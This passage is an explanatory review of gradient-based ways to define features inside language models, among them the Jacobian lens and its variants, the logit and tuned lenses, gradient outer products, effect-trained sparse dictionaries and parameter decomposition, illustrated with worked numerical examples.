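For example, suppose a push changes the final activation by (1, 0) in one text and by (−1, 0) in another. Both responses have size 1 but average to zero, so the context coherence is zero and J maps the direction to zero. If the two responses are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71, so the direction keeps 71% of its strength. A document's topic would tend to have high lag coherence because it matters in much the same way throughout the text. The grammatical type of the current word would have low lag coherence because its effect changes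 from word to word.

Ostrow and colleagues tested this account on a small transformer that predicted artificial sequences. The sequences depended on hidden states moving around rings. They could control how long each state persisted and how fast it moved, and from these settings they could predict which directions would be strongest in the transformer's J-lens. In their theory, a direction can have a large effect in every text and still be averaged out of J if the effect differs from text to text.

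Each token's J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of J's main input directions. The weight of a direction depends on how strongly J amplifies it and on how closely the resulting output matches the token's unembedding row. If J amplifies only a few directions, the vectors for all tokens must be mixtures of those few.

### Steering and swapping with J-lens vectors

Steering with a J-lens vector depends on the coordinates a model uses for its activations, but reading with it does not. Suppose a model stored the first entry of its activation at twice the scale, with later weights halved to compensate. The activation (1, 3) would become (2, 3), and the spider vector (10, 11.5) would become (5, 11.5). The spider score would still be 44.5. But a push along (5, 11.5) in the new units is a push along (2.5, 11.5) in the old ones, not along (10, 11.5). Murphy and Brostow prove the general version: only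 the products v·δ are independent of the coordinates a model uses. Which direction is steepest depends on how length is measured, and the J-lens uses the ordinary length of the residual stream vector.

Gurnee and colleagues also introduced a more selective intervention, the swap, which exchanges one concept for another. It puts the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and finds the activation's coordinates c along them:

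c = V⁺h

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so V⁺h contains the coordinates of the combination of the two vectors closest to h, and σ swaps those coordinates. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors does not change.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.6, 0.8, 5). The activation equals 2 times the spider vector, plus 1 times the ant vector, plus (0, 0, 5), so the coordinates are 2 and 1. Dot products would have given 2.6 and 2.2 instead, because the two vectors overlap, as "cat" and "happy" did in the earlier example. Swapping the coordinates 2 and 1 changes the activation to (2.2, 1.6, 5).

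If the model computes its answer from this representation of "spider", the swap should change the answer from 8 to 6. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Its answer was soccer, but swapping the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" changed the answer to rugby.

### J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has entries, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole space. Any activation can therefore be written as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, usually in many different ways, so being such a sum does not distinguish one activation from another. But Gurnee and colleagues observed that only about 25 J-lens vectors were meaningfully active at a time, so they define J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. They usually set k to 25 or less and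 acknowledge that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose k = 1, the activation has two entries, and the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). These vectors span the plane, but J-space consists only of the three rays from the origin through them. It isn't a linear subspace, because a subspace containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also contain their sum, (1, 1), and the negative of the first, (−1, 0), and neither is on any of the rays. For larger k, each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones. The sum of two points in J-space may need up to 2k vectors.

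Any activation then has a J-space component, which is the nearest point in J-space, and a remainder. In the example, the activation (3, 1) has the J-space component (3, 0) and the remainder (0, 1). Nobody can check every choice of 25 tokens for a real model, so Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds vectors one at a time and adjusts their coefficients as it goes. The tokens it selects often give a better list of concepts than the 25 highest-scoring tokens, because several near-synonyms can all score highly when one of them would be enough to account for the activation.

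To compare different versions of J-space, such as one built with a larger vocabulary, they use the distance d(x) from an activation x to the nearest point of the set. Two versions F and G are close if these distances are similar for the activations that the model actually produces:

Δ(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

Two sets can therefore be close even if they share no vectors. The paper's formula for d doesn't quite fit the rest of the definition, because it projects onto the full span of each group of vectors, which would allow negative coefficients.

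The definition resembles that of an SAE dictionary, but J-lens vectors come from effects on the output rather than from training to reconstruct the activations. They therefore needn't reproduce much of the activation, and the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the averaging may explain arbitrarily much or little of the variance, so the low figure is not by itself evidence that the method has failed.

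Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" in a second sense, to mean the angles between the J-lens vectors, and they set no limit on how many vectors can combine.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens is the latest of several methods that turn a middle-layer activation into a list of tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the simplest, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to the middle-layer activation, which is the same as using the identity matrix for J. This would be exact if every layer represented "spider" in the same direction as the last layer. In the two-entry example, the logit lens gives the activation (1, 3) a score of 2.5 for "spider" and 3 for "web", so it ranks "web" first, whereas the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

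The logit lens doesn't account for the fact that later layers can rotate or mix the outputs of earlier layers. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. They proposed the tuned lens, which learns a matrix and an offset for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

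The tuned lens is a form of regression, so it can use any correlation between the activation and the output. Suppose two entries of the activation are always high at the same time, and the model then outputs "8", but only the second entry causes this. A regression may give weight to both entries. The J-lens would give the first entry no weight, because the derivative of the "8" score with respect to that entry is zero.

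Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a prompt where the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". They number the layers by depth, from 0 (first) to 100 (last). The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but produced unrelated word fragments before layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. It had in effect learned to predict the answer from early signs, which pushed the intermediate step, "Mars", down the list.

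### Tests of the three lenses

To measure the difference, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that each require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. One set uses arithmetic, where the intermediate is a number that the model must work out first. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* uses similar versions of the other five, with examples such as these:

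| Task | Prompt | Hidden concept |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step fact | the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is | Mars |
| Foreign language | lo opuesto de "grande" es | small |
| Association | She couldn't buy groceries anymore without strangers whispering, pointing, and holding up their phones. | fame |
| Misspelling | We made a reservation at our favorite resturant | restaurant |
| Poetry | A wagging tail came bounding through the fog, | dog |

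In the poetry task, the hidden concept is the word that the model plans to rhyme with "fog".

A lens recovers the concept at k if the word appears among its top k tokens at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first. The J-lens scored highest on all six tasks. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. The next token in those two tasks is a full stop or a line break, so a method that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

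This test checks whether a lens ranks relevant words highly, but doesn't penalize a lens for ranking irrelevant words highly too. The J-lens did this when Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to interpret how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. It ranked the same unrelated tokens highly at many layers.

The test also assumes that the model goes through the intermediate step, so Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the directions affect the answer. They ablated each lens's vector for the hidden concept and measured the change in the model's output probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For two-step facts, ablating the J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. They also swapped one hidden concept for another. At all three model sizes they tried, the model switched to the matching answer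 substantially more often with J-lens vectors than with the other lenses' vectors. The swap is more convincing evidence than the ablation. An ablation could have a large effect because it removes something general that many answers need, but removing it would not produce the right answer for a different planet.

The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is the most accurate at every layer, as expected from its training. The J-lens is the least accurate, below even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this "a feature rather than a defect". On the spider prompt, a lens that shows "spider" in the middle layers gets the next token wrong, because the model is about to say "8". It would score better if it left out the intermediate step, as the tuned lens tends to do.

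The argument is sound for prompts with a known intermediate step, where the other tests show that the J-lens does better. For other text, next-token accuracy is easy to measure, and without it there is no general standard for judging whether a readout is right. If the J-lens shows an unexpected word in an ordinary document, the word could reflect an unstated intermediate step in the model's computation, or it could be an error.

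In the first third of the network, the logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors for the same token are nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.9. The tuned lens still predicts better than the logit lens there, almost entirely because of its learned offset, which is the same for every input. J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to both. Between about layers 38 and 58, their cosine with the logit-lens vectors rises from near 0 to around 0.7, but the readouts still disagree. Most cases where the J-lens shows a concept that the logit lens misses occur in these layers. The readouts then converge, and in the last few layers all three methods show the next token.

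### Which parts of the recipe matter

Gurnee and colleagues varied most of the choices in the method and found that the results changed little. Using the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean, or a different kind of text, made little difference. Stopping before the last layer and taking the mean recovered hidden concepts slightly better. They also tried holding the attention pattern fixed, so that a push could change what information attention moves between positions but not which positions it comes from. This sometimes gave vectors with larger causal effects.

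When fitted on just ten prompts, the J-lens beat the other two lenses, and using 1,000 improved it modestly. A single prompt of 128 tokens contains more than 8,000 pairs of positions, so the average over ten prompts already includes many different effects. Fitting the lens on ten prompts also takes a hundredth of the compute needed for 1,000.

The effect on future tokens matters more than the effect on the present one. Gurnee and colleagues tried one version of the lens that counts only the effect on the present position and another that counts only the effect on later positions. An outside reviewer of the paper noted that the present-position version beat the logit lens only slightly, so most of the gain on these tests comes from including future tokens. This makes sense for a concept like "spider", because the token after "webs" in the prompt is "is", and a method that considers only the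 next token is unlikely to connect the activation at "webs" with spiders. However, the tests may understate the present-position version's advantage over the logit lens, because they count a hit at any layer and the logit lens already works well in the later ones.

Future tokens can be important even if their Jacobians are small, because a Jacobian's size doesn't measure its usefulness. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the largest Jacobians as concentrated on pairs of nearby positions and on a few positions that stand out across a whole prompt. It proposes keeping only the largest Jacobians and treating the rest as noise. But when t′ = t, the residual stream carries the activation straight to the last layer, which adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian. The logit lens already includes this part, so the present position could contribute much of the Jacobian's size and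 still add little new information.

### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether these layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words or the J-lens just can't read them. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives evidence that the method is at least part of the problem. The R-lens works like the J-lens but changes the rules for the backward pass so that fewer errors build up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2 (counting layers one by one), while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14.

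The R-lens recovered more hidden concepts than the J-lens in all the models tested except the smallest of each type, and its advantage grew with model size. In nearly all the models, ablating the R-lens vector for the hidden concept also reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions much more than ablating the J-lens vector did.

These results complicate the idea that a feature is the direction given by the gradient, because the R-lens departs from the true gradient by design. One change is to the slope it uses for the activation function x·s(x), where s(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 1, the true slope is 0.93, but the R-lens uses s(1) = 0.73, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the function's value at x = 1. The true slope predicts the effect of a small change in x, while the straight line gives the exact effect of removing x entirely. Ablation is a removal, which may be part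 of why the R-lens does better on that test.

Another refinement, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines similar changes to the backward pass with a different way of averaging. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and takes a weighted sum of the eight averages. The weights, which can be negative, are chosen to best reveal the hidden concept on a set of practice questions. In the experiments on fine-tuning, the J++-lens did not raise the same unrelated tokens at many layers, as the J-lens did. But it needs questions with known intermediate steps, whereas the J-lens needs only the model and some ordinary text.

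## Other definitions of a feature built from gradients

The J-lens is one of several methods that look for features by examining how later layers use an activation. Apollo Research's 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the most direct argument for this approach. It distinguishes features of the activations, which are patterns in the numbers at some layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. The post argues that SAEs and PCA are likely to find features of the activations because they decompose one layer's activations in isolation.

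### What activations leave out

Activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on some complicated curve, but processes them as if they were unrelated. Its activations will lie on a curve too, and someone studying them could easily mistake the curve for something the network had learned. Text has far more statistical structure than any model can learn to use, so a language model's activations probably contain many such patterns.

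Another reason is that it can take several neurons to compute one quantity. In the post's example, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only one direction in their activation space. A version with four neurons is small enough to work through:

h = (max(0, x), max(0, x − 1), max(0, −x), max(0, −x − 1))

The next layer adds these up with weights (1, 2, 1, 2), which gives exactly x² at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At x = 2, for example, h is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the sum is 4. If those five inputs are equally common, the top principal component is about (0.65, 0.27, −0.65, −0.27) and explains 73% of the variance. It separates positive from negative x, a distinction that squaring removes, and it is perpendicular to (1, 2, 1, 2). The gradient of the output with respect to h is (1, 2, 1, 2) for every input, so a single gradient gives the right direction. A commenter under the post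 made this point about the original example.

With a single output, a researcher could also find the direction from the next layer's weights. The post therefore extends the example to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. These groups overlap, and the next layer may use only one direction from each. An SAE trained on this layer would probably find many directions that look meaningful because they are active on the relevant inputs, but few that the next layer uses.

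Some commenters replied that researchers can still find directions from activations and then test them by steering or ablation. But a direction close to the one the model uses would pass the same test. Another commenter argued that a dictionary with an entry for "red square" is informative even if the model stores colour and shape separately. One author answered that the same argument would justify treating single neurons as features, since they contain all the information too, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out how later layers use that information. The authors accept that their argument isn't conclusive, and doubt that any existing gradient-based method handles all their examples.

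Gradients alone may also not be enough. One commenter pointed out that even if we completely understand how a classifier separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe unless we know what A and B are, which we have to learn from the data.

In a network trained to classify images, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, found that the Jacobian lies largely within the directions along which the activations vary. They explain this by the fact that gradient descent builds each update to a weight matrix from the activations that the matrix receives. But capturing the Jacobian took substantially more principal components than capturing the activations, partly because later layers rely on some directions that vary little. So activations considerably narrow the search for important directions, but their variance is a poor guide to which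 directions matter most.

### Effects that change sign

A mean Jacobian such as the J-lens loses effects that cancel between contexts, and in some cases nothing remains. Suppose the output is the product of two entries of the activation:

f = h₁ · h₂

The gradient is (h₂, h₁). If each entry is 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | output | gradient |
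|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) |

The average gradient is (0, 0), even though the two entries completely determine the output. The same happens for any independent entries with mean zero. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text containing "today is opposite day", which should reverse the usual effect of many concepts that follow.

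One remedy is to average the outer product of each gradient g with itself, g gᵀ. For the gradient (1, 1) this is a matrix of four ones. For (−1, 1) the diagonal entries are still 1, but the other two are −1. Over the four cases the off-diagonal entries cancel and the diagonal ones don't, so the average is the identity matrix. With several outputs, the Jacobian takes the place of the gradient:

M = average of JᵀJ

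For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average of ‖Jv‖², the squared change in the output per unit step along v. The eigenvalues of M therefore rank its eigenvectors by how sensitive the output is to each one. The top eigenvector is the direction in which small steps change the output most, regardless of sign.

In the product example, M shows that both entries matter but loses the sign, because v and −v always have the same sensitivity. M is the identity matrix here, so it gives every direction in the plane the same score and doesn't distinguish h₁ and h₂ from each other or from a rotated pair of axes.

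The two averages can rank features in opposite orders. If the output is h₁·h₂ + 0.5h₃, with h₃ independent of the others, the average gradient is (0, 0, 0.5), while M has 1, 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal. Only h₃ is nonzero in the average gradient, yet M ranks it last. In general, M is the outer product of the average gradient with itself plus the covariance of the gradients, so it combines steady effects with effects that vary. Which average to use depends on the purpose. Discarding effects that depend on context suits the J-lens, but someone searching for everything that influences the output would miss a lot by doing so.

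It isn't clear how often effects cancel like this in language models. Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which a visible key determined whether the next token showed a hidden state or its opposite. When both keys were equally common, an ideal predictor would have a mean Jacobian of zero for that state. In the trained transformers, much more of the effect remained after averaging, which may mean that transformers tend to learn representations that work the same way in every context.

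They also propose a family of lenses for effects that change in a regular way along the text. Each lens multiplies the Jacobian for a position τ tokens later by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. With ω = π, this factor alternates between −1 and 1, so an effect that flips sign at every token keeps its full strength, whereas the J-lens averages it to zero. In the small transformers, different values of ω selected hidden states that moved at different speeds.

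### Directions of greatest sensitivity

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, a 2026 paper, traces the average gradient outer product back to work in statistics from 1989. Its recent use in deep learning began with a conjecture about training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that for each layer's weight matrix W,

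WᵀW ∝ average of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. The left side measures how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, and the right side measures how sensitive the output is to it. For a network with a single neuron, f = φ(w·x), the relation is exact, because every gradient is a multiple of w. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers.

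The same matrix can show that a network relies on the wrong part of its input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces. It was right 91% of the time, but its gradients were largest around the eyes. Giving every face the same lips reduced accuracy by less than 4%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27%.

The proportionality is an empirical pattern, not a law. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a different relation from the fact that the loss gradient is zero once training has converged. This relation generally fit better than the proportionality in five-layer networks trained on two standard image datasets.

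The most informative comparison with activation-based methods comes from physics. PolarBERT is a transformer that condenses each event recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, into a vector with 256 entries. A small network, the direction head, uses this vector to estimate where the neutrino came from. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) computed M for the direction head over 8,000 events and compared M's top eigenvector with directions from an SAE, linear probes and PCA.

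The eigenvector was stable, moving by only 5.6 degrees on a separate set of events. Its cosine was at most 0.15 with every SAE direction that had a confirmed physical meaning, and with the probes for quantities such as total charge. Its cosines with the two leading principal components were higher, at 0.62 and 0.52. Small steps along the eigenvector changed the predicted direction, so the head is sensitive to something that none of the named concepts describes.

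This one axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity but 0% of the sensitivity for the median event, because M gives more weight to events with large gradients. Suppose nine events have the gradient (0, 0.1) and a tenth has (3, 0). M then has 0.9 and 0.009 on its diagonal, so the first axis has 99% of the sensitivity even though nine of the ten events have no sensitivity to it. Scaling every gradient to length one before averaging would reverse the ranking, but it would also give full weight to events where the output barely responds to anything. A high share of average sensitivity therefore doesn't show that a model usually relies on a direction.

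Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same vectors to predict the size of the error in the direction. This head's top axis accounted for 78% of its total sensitivity and a median of 77% for single events. One SAE entry responded to bright events with little noise. Removing it changed the direction head's error by only 0.03 degrees but clearly raised the error that the second head predicted. A gradient-based feature is therefore always defined relative to some output. In a language model, one could likewise choose to take gradients of the next token's score, of later tokens' scores or of the whole final residual stream.

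The name "Jacobian lens" has become confusing because *JLD* (2026), a paper on image models, uses it for the top 64 eigenvectors of M. These eigenvectors account for 76.5% of the total sensitivity of the encoder the paper studied. They have no connection to tokens, and they come from averaging JᵀJ rather than J.

### Gradients of a probe

In their most widespread use on language models, gradient outer products are computed from the gradients of a separate predictor, not those of the language model. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, label a set of prompts for a concept such as "harmful", sometimes as few as 64, and train a non-linear predictor on the activations at each layer. They average the outer products of the predictor's gradients, use the resulting matrix to reweight the directions of activation space, and train again. After a few rounds, they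 take the matrix's top eigenvector as the concept's direction. The work appeared in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News.

Like a linear probe, the predictor never uses the language model's later layers. Its gradients therefore show what the predictor is sensitive to, which may differ from what the model is sensitive to. This makes the definition activation-based, even though the formula is the same as in the neutrino study.

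Unlike a linear probe, the predictor can learn concepts that depend on several directions together. Suppose a concept is present when h₁ and h₂ in the earlier table have the same sign. The cases with the concept and the cases without it then both average to zero, so the difference of means gives no direction, and a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. A non-linear predictor can learn the rule, and its gradients will span the plane of h₁ and h₂.

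The method's advantage over logistic regression varies between tests. On one test of detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B, its best single layer reached 91.6%, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions learned from question answering to a more general set of texts, the method reached 82.0% and logistic regression 71.0%. They also used these directions to steer Llama, for example towards Shakespearean English, which is evidence that the directions affect the model's output.

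Steering requires knowing which direction along an eigenvector increases the concept, but the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign by checking whether the eigenvector correlates positively or negatively with the concept's labels. Without labels, the eigenvector could point toward either more or less of something.

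### Dictionaries trained on effects

An ordinary SAE learns its dictionary by reconstructing activations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) proposed training the dictionary to preserve the model's output instead. The neutrino study uses a version of this objective:

L = d(g(ĥ), g(h)) + α‖h − ĥ‖²

Here g is the rest of the model, and d measures the difference between the outputs for the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Training backpropagates through g, so the later layers influence what the dictionary learns. At α = 0, the loss measures the reconstruction only by its effect on the output.

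The four neurons that compute x² show both the appeal of this objective and a weakness. At x = 2, h is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the output is 4. The reconstruction (0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8) is very different from h but also gives 4, and a dictionary with a single entry along (1, 2, 1, 2) would preserve every output. But the reconstruction (4, 0, 0, 0) gives 4 as well, so a single entry along (1, 0, 0, 0) could do the same. When α = 0, the objective scores these two decoder directions equally, even though the output depends only on the component of h along the first. The reconstruction term helps to distinguish them, but it also partly rewards the dictionary for describing the data.

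In the neutrino model, dictionaries trained only to preserve the predicted direction had no entry for bright events with little noise. The best candidate separated these events from the contrasting group with a score of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Dictionaries trained with the reconstruction term added did have entries for them, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88, but those entries didn't affect the predicted direction. The entries that did affect it had a cosine of about 0.8 with the leading sensitivity directions. Two different ways of measuring effects on the output thus roughly agreed, and neither led to the concepts that the ordinary SAE had found.

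Some SAEs keep only the k largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) also uses gradients to choose which coefficients to keep. An entry with a coefficient of 1 may then be kept over one with a coefficient of 3 if the larger coefficient is along a direction that barely affects the output and the smaller one has a much larger effect. At the same size and sparsity, the resulting dictionaries preserved more of the model's output, and their entries were better for steering and no harder for human reviewers to interpret.

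*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how features in an MLP's input affect features in its output, rather than the model's final output. It trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and penalizes the Jacobian between their coefficients so that each input feature affects only a few output features. If 32 coefficients are active on each side, the Jacobian has at most 32² = 1,024 non-zero entries, so the penalty is practical to compute even for large dictionaries.

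Two dictionaries can produce a sparse Jacobian even if their features don't belong to the model. If the data lie on a curve and the MLP only rotates it, one dictionary could cut the curve into short pieces and the other could cut the rotated curve the same way. Each piece would then affect exactly one piece of the rotated curve, even though the MLP would rotate any other set of points the same way. A commenter on the Apollo post raised this problem for related methods that fit dictionaries to two layers at once. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) states that further progress still requires tools that separate what the SAE imposes from what the network contains.

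### Gradients with respect to the weights

A gradient can also measure how the output responds to a change in the weights, θ. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by the dot product of these gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), with both gradients taken with respect to θ

Under one gradient-based definition, the features of an input x are the entries of the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to its parameters. K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients at x and x′. If K is large, a training step that raises the output for x will also raise it for x′. Take the network f(x) = a · max(0, wx), with a = 2 and w = 3. At x = 1, the gradient with respect to (a, w) is (3, 2). At x = 2 it is (6, 4), so K for these two inputs is 18 + 8 = 26. At x = −1 the neuron is off and the gradient is (0, 0), so K is zero for any pair that includes this input.

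The first entry of the gradient is the neuron's activation. More generally, the gradient with respect to each output weight equals the activation it multiplies, so these features include the last hidden layer's activations. They also include an entry for each earlier weight.

The kernel works best as a description of networks whose features don't change. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) places two-layer networks with very large starting weights in this "kernel regime", where the gradients stay nearly constant during training. With small starting weights, the neurons learn new features one at a time and the loss falls in steps. For example, a network trained on modular addition learns waves of different frequencies, starting with the one that has the largest coefficient. The kernel is more useful for the theory of training than for interpreting a trained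 language model, because language models learn features and a gradient with one entry per weight has no obvious entry for "spider".

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece projects the activation onto v and multiplies u by the result. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0, 1), the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on v, so the piece outputs (0, 2). The activation (0.8, −0.6) has a projection of zero, so the piece outputs (0, 0).

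The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or in part, should not change the output. The first version of the method estimated each piece's importance from gradients. In a comment on the Apollo post, a researcher who had worked with such estimates called them brittle and painful to train with. Later versions remove pieces and measure the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations of removals that do the most damage.

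Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces were interpretable, and the decomposition showed less feature splitting than comparable dictionaries. In one attention layer, two pieces together detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited some pieces by hand, which changed the model's predictions about emotions in a predictable way. The model is tiny by current standards, so it is not yet known whether the method works at the scale where safety questions arise.

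### Jacobians that reproduce one output

All the averages above describe a typical effect. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, goes to the other extreme and computes matrices that reproduce the model's output on a single prompt:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the vectors of the input tokens, and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token.

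The ordinary Jacobian describes changes in the output, not the output itself, so it doesn't satisfy this equation. Golden's "detached Jacobian" treats each non-linear step as a multiplication and holds the multiplier fixed. For the activation function x·s(x), it holds s(x) fixed, as the R-lens does, so it reproduces the function's value exactly. Golden also fixes the attention pattern and the divisor in each rescaling step. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

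For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". A few singular vectors accounted for most of each matrix. The output vectors corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and the input vectors to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words with no clear connection to the prompt. The matrices fail even for inputs close to this prompt, so they can help explain one prediction but don't provide a direction that represents a concept across prompts.

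Reproducing the output exactly is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many matrices can do it. For the product h₁·h₂ at the point (3, 2), the output is 6. Holding h₁ fixed gives the row (0, 3), and holding h₂ fixed gives (2, 0). Multiplied by the point, both rows give 6, but the first gives all the credit to h₂ and the second gives it all to h₁. The true gradient, (2, 3), credits both entries and gives 12. Attention similarly multiplies the pattern that determines which positions to read by the information at those positions. Golden's choice to fix the pattern gives all the credit to the information, so a concept that matters only because it directs attention to the right word would get none.

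## When the two definitions give the same direction

A difference of means and a gradient both have as many components as the residual stream, so their cosine is easy to compute, but they describe different things. A difference of means is the change in activation between a typical text without spiders and a typical text about spiders, so it shows the direction in which the model writes the concept. A gradient shows how later layers read the concept, because its dot product with any small change in the activation approximates the effect on the output.

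A probe's weight vector comes from activations, but it is a read direction because it is used only in dot products with activations. The reader here is an outside observer, not the rest of the model. So the activation-based definition covers both written directions, such as differences of means and SAE decoder directions, and read directions, such as probe weights and SAE encoder directions.

Confusing the direction that adds a concept with the direction that reads it can spoil an experiment. In the earlier example, "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). The probe vectors that read each concept without interference from the other are (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy". Steering with (1, 0) raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged. Steering with the "cat" probe vector lowers the "happy" reading by about 0.94.

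Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers routinely add probe weights to activations, because a computer stores both as arrays of the same length. The ablation formula h − (h·v̂)v̂ uses the same vector v̂ to read from the activation h, in the dot product, and to write to it, in the subtraction.

### Changing the basis

As the J-lens vectors showed, a gradient changes when a model stores its activations in different coordinates and later layers compensate. If the model stores Mh in place of h, where M is an invertible matrix, written directions change in the same way as activations, but gradients change by the inverse transpose:

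h → Mh

v → M⁻ᵀv

If M = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first entry, and the written direction and the gradient are both (1, 1), then the written direction becomes (2, 1) and the gradient becomes (0.5, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, so the two vectors, which were identical, are now 37 degrees apart, although the model behaves exactly as before. If M multiplied the first entry by 10, the cosine would fall to 0.2. The dot product is 2 in every case, because M⁻ᵀ cancels M.

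Whether a written direction and a read direction are the same depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting read directions into written ones works in every basis, except the rule that sends everything to zero. The conversion needs an inner product, such as the ordinary dot product, which is a choice of how to measure lengths and angles.

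Real models don't allow every M. Most transformer layers normalise the residual stream before using it, and Murphy and Brostow prove that this rules out stretching and shearing. RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, rescales each vector to a fixed length, which is √2 in two dimensions. Stretching by diag(2, 1) turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), but RMSNorm maps both to (1.41, 0). It also maps (0, 1), which the stretch leaves unchanged, to (0, 1.41). A matrix relating the normalised vectors before and after the stretch would therefore have to be the identity. But RMSNorm leaves (1, 1) unchanged and maps its stretched version, (2, 1), to (1.26, 0.63), so no fixed matrix in the next layer can correct for the stretch.

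The next layer can undo only rotations (including reflections) combined with a single overall scale, and these preserve every angle. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries, allows an additional shift along the direction in which all entries are equal. J-lens vectors are perpendicular to that direction, so the shift doesn't change their angles either.

Attention may lack this protection. An attention head computes how much one position reads from another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In the basic design, stretching all the keys along one direction and shrinking the queries to match leaves these products unchanged, so the angle between two keys is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting keys that are too similar in angle. It could delete different tokens under two sets of weights that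 compute the same function.

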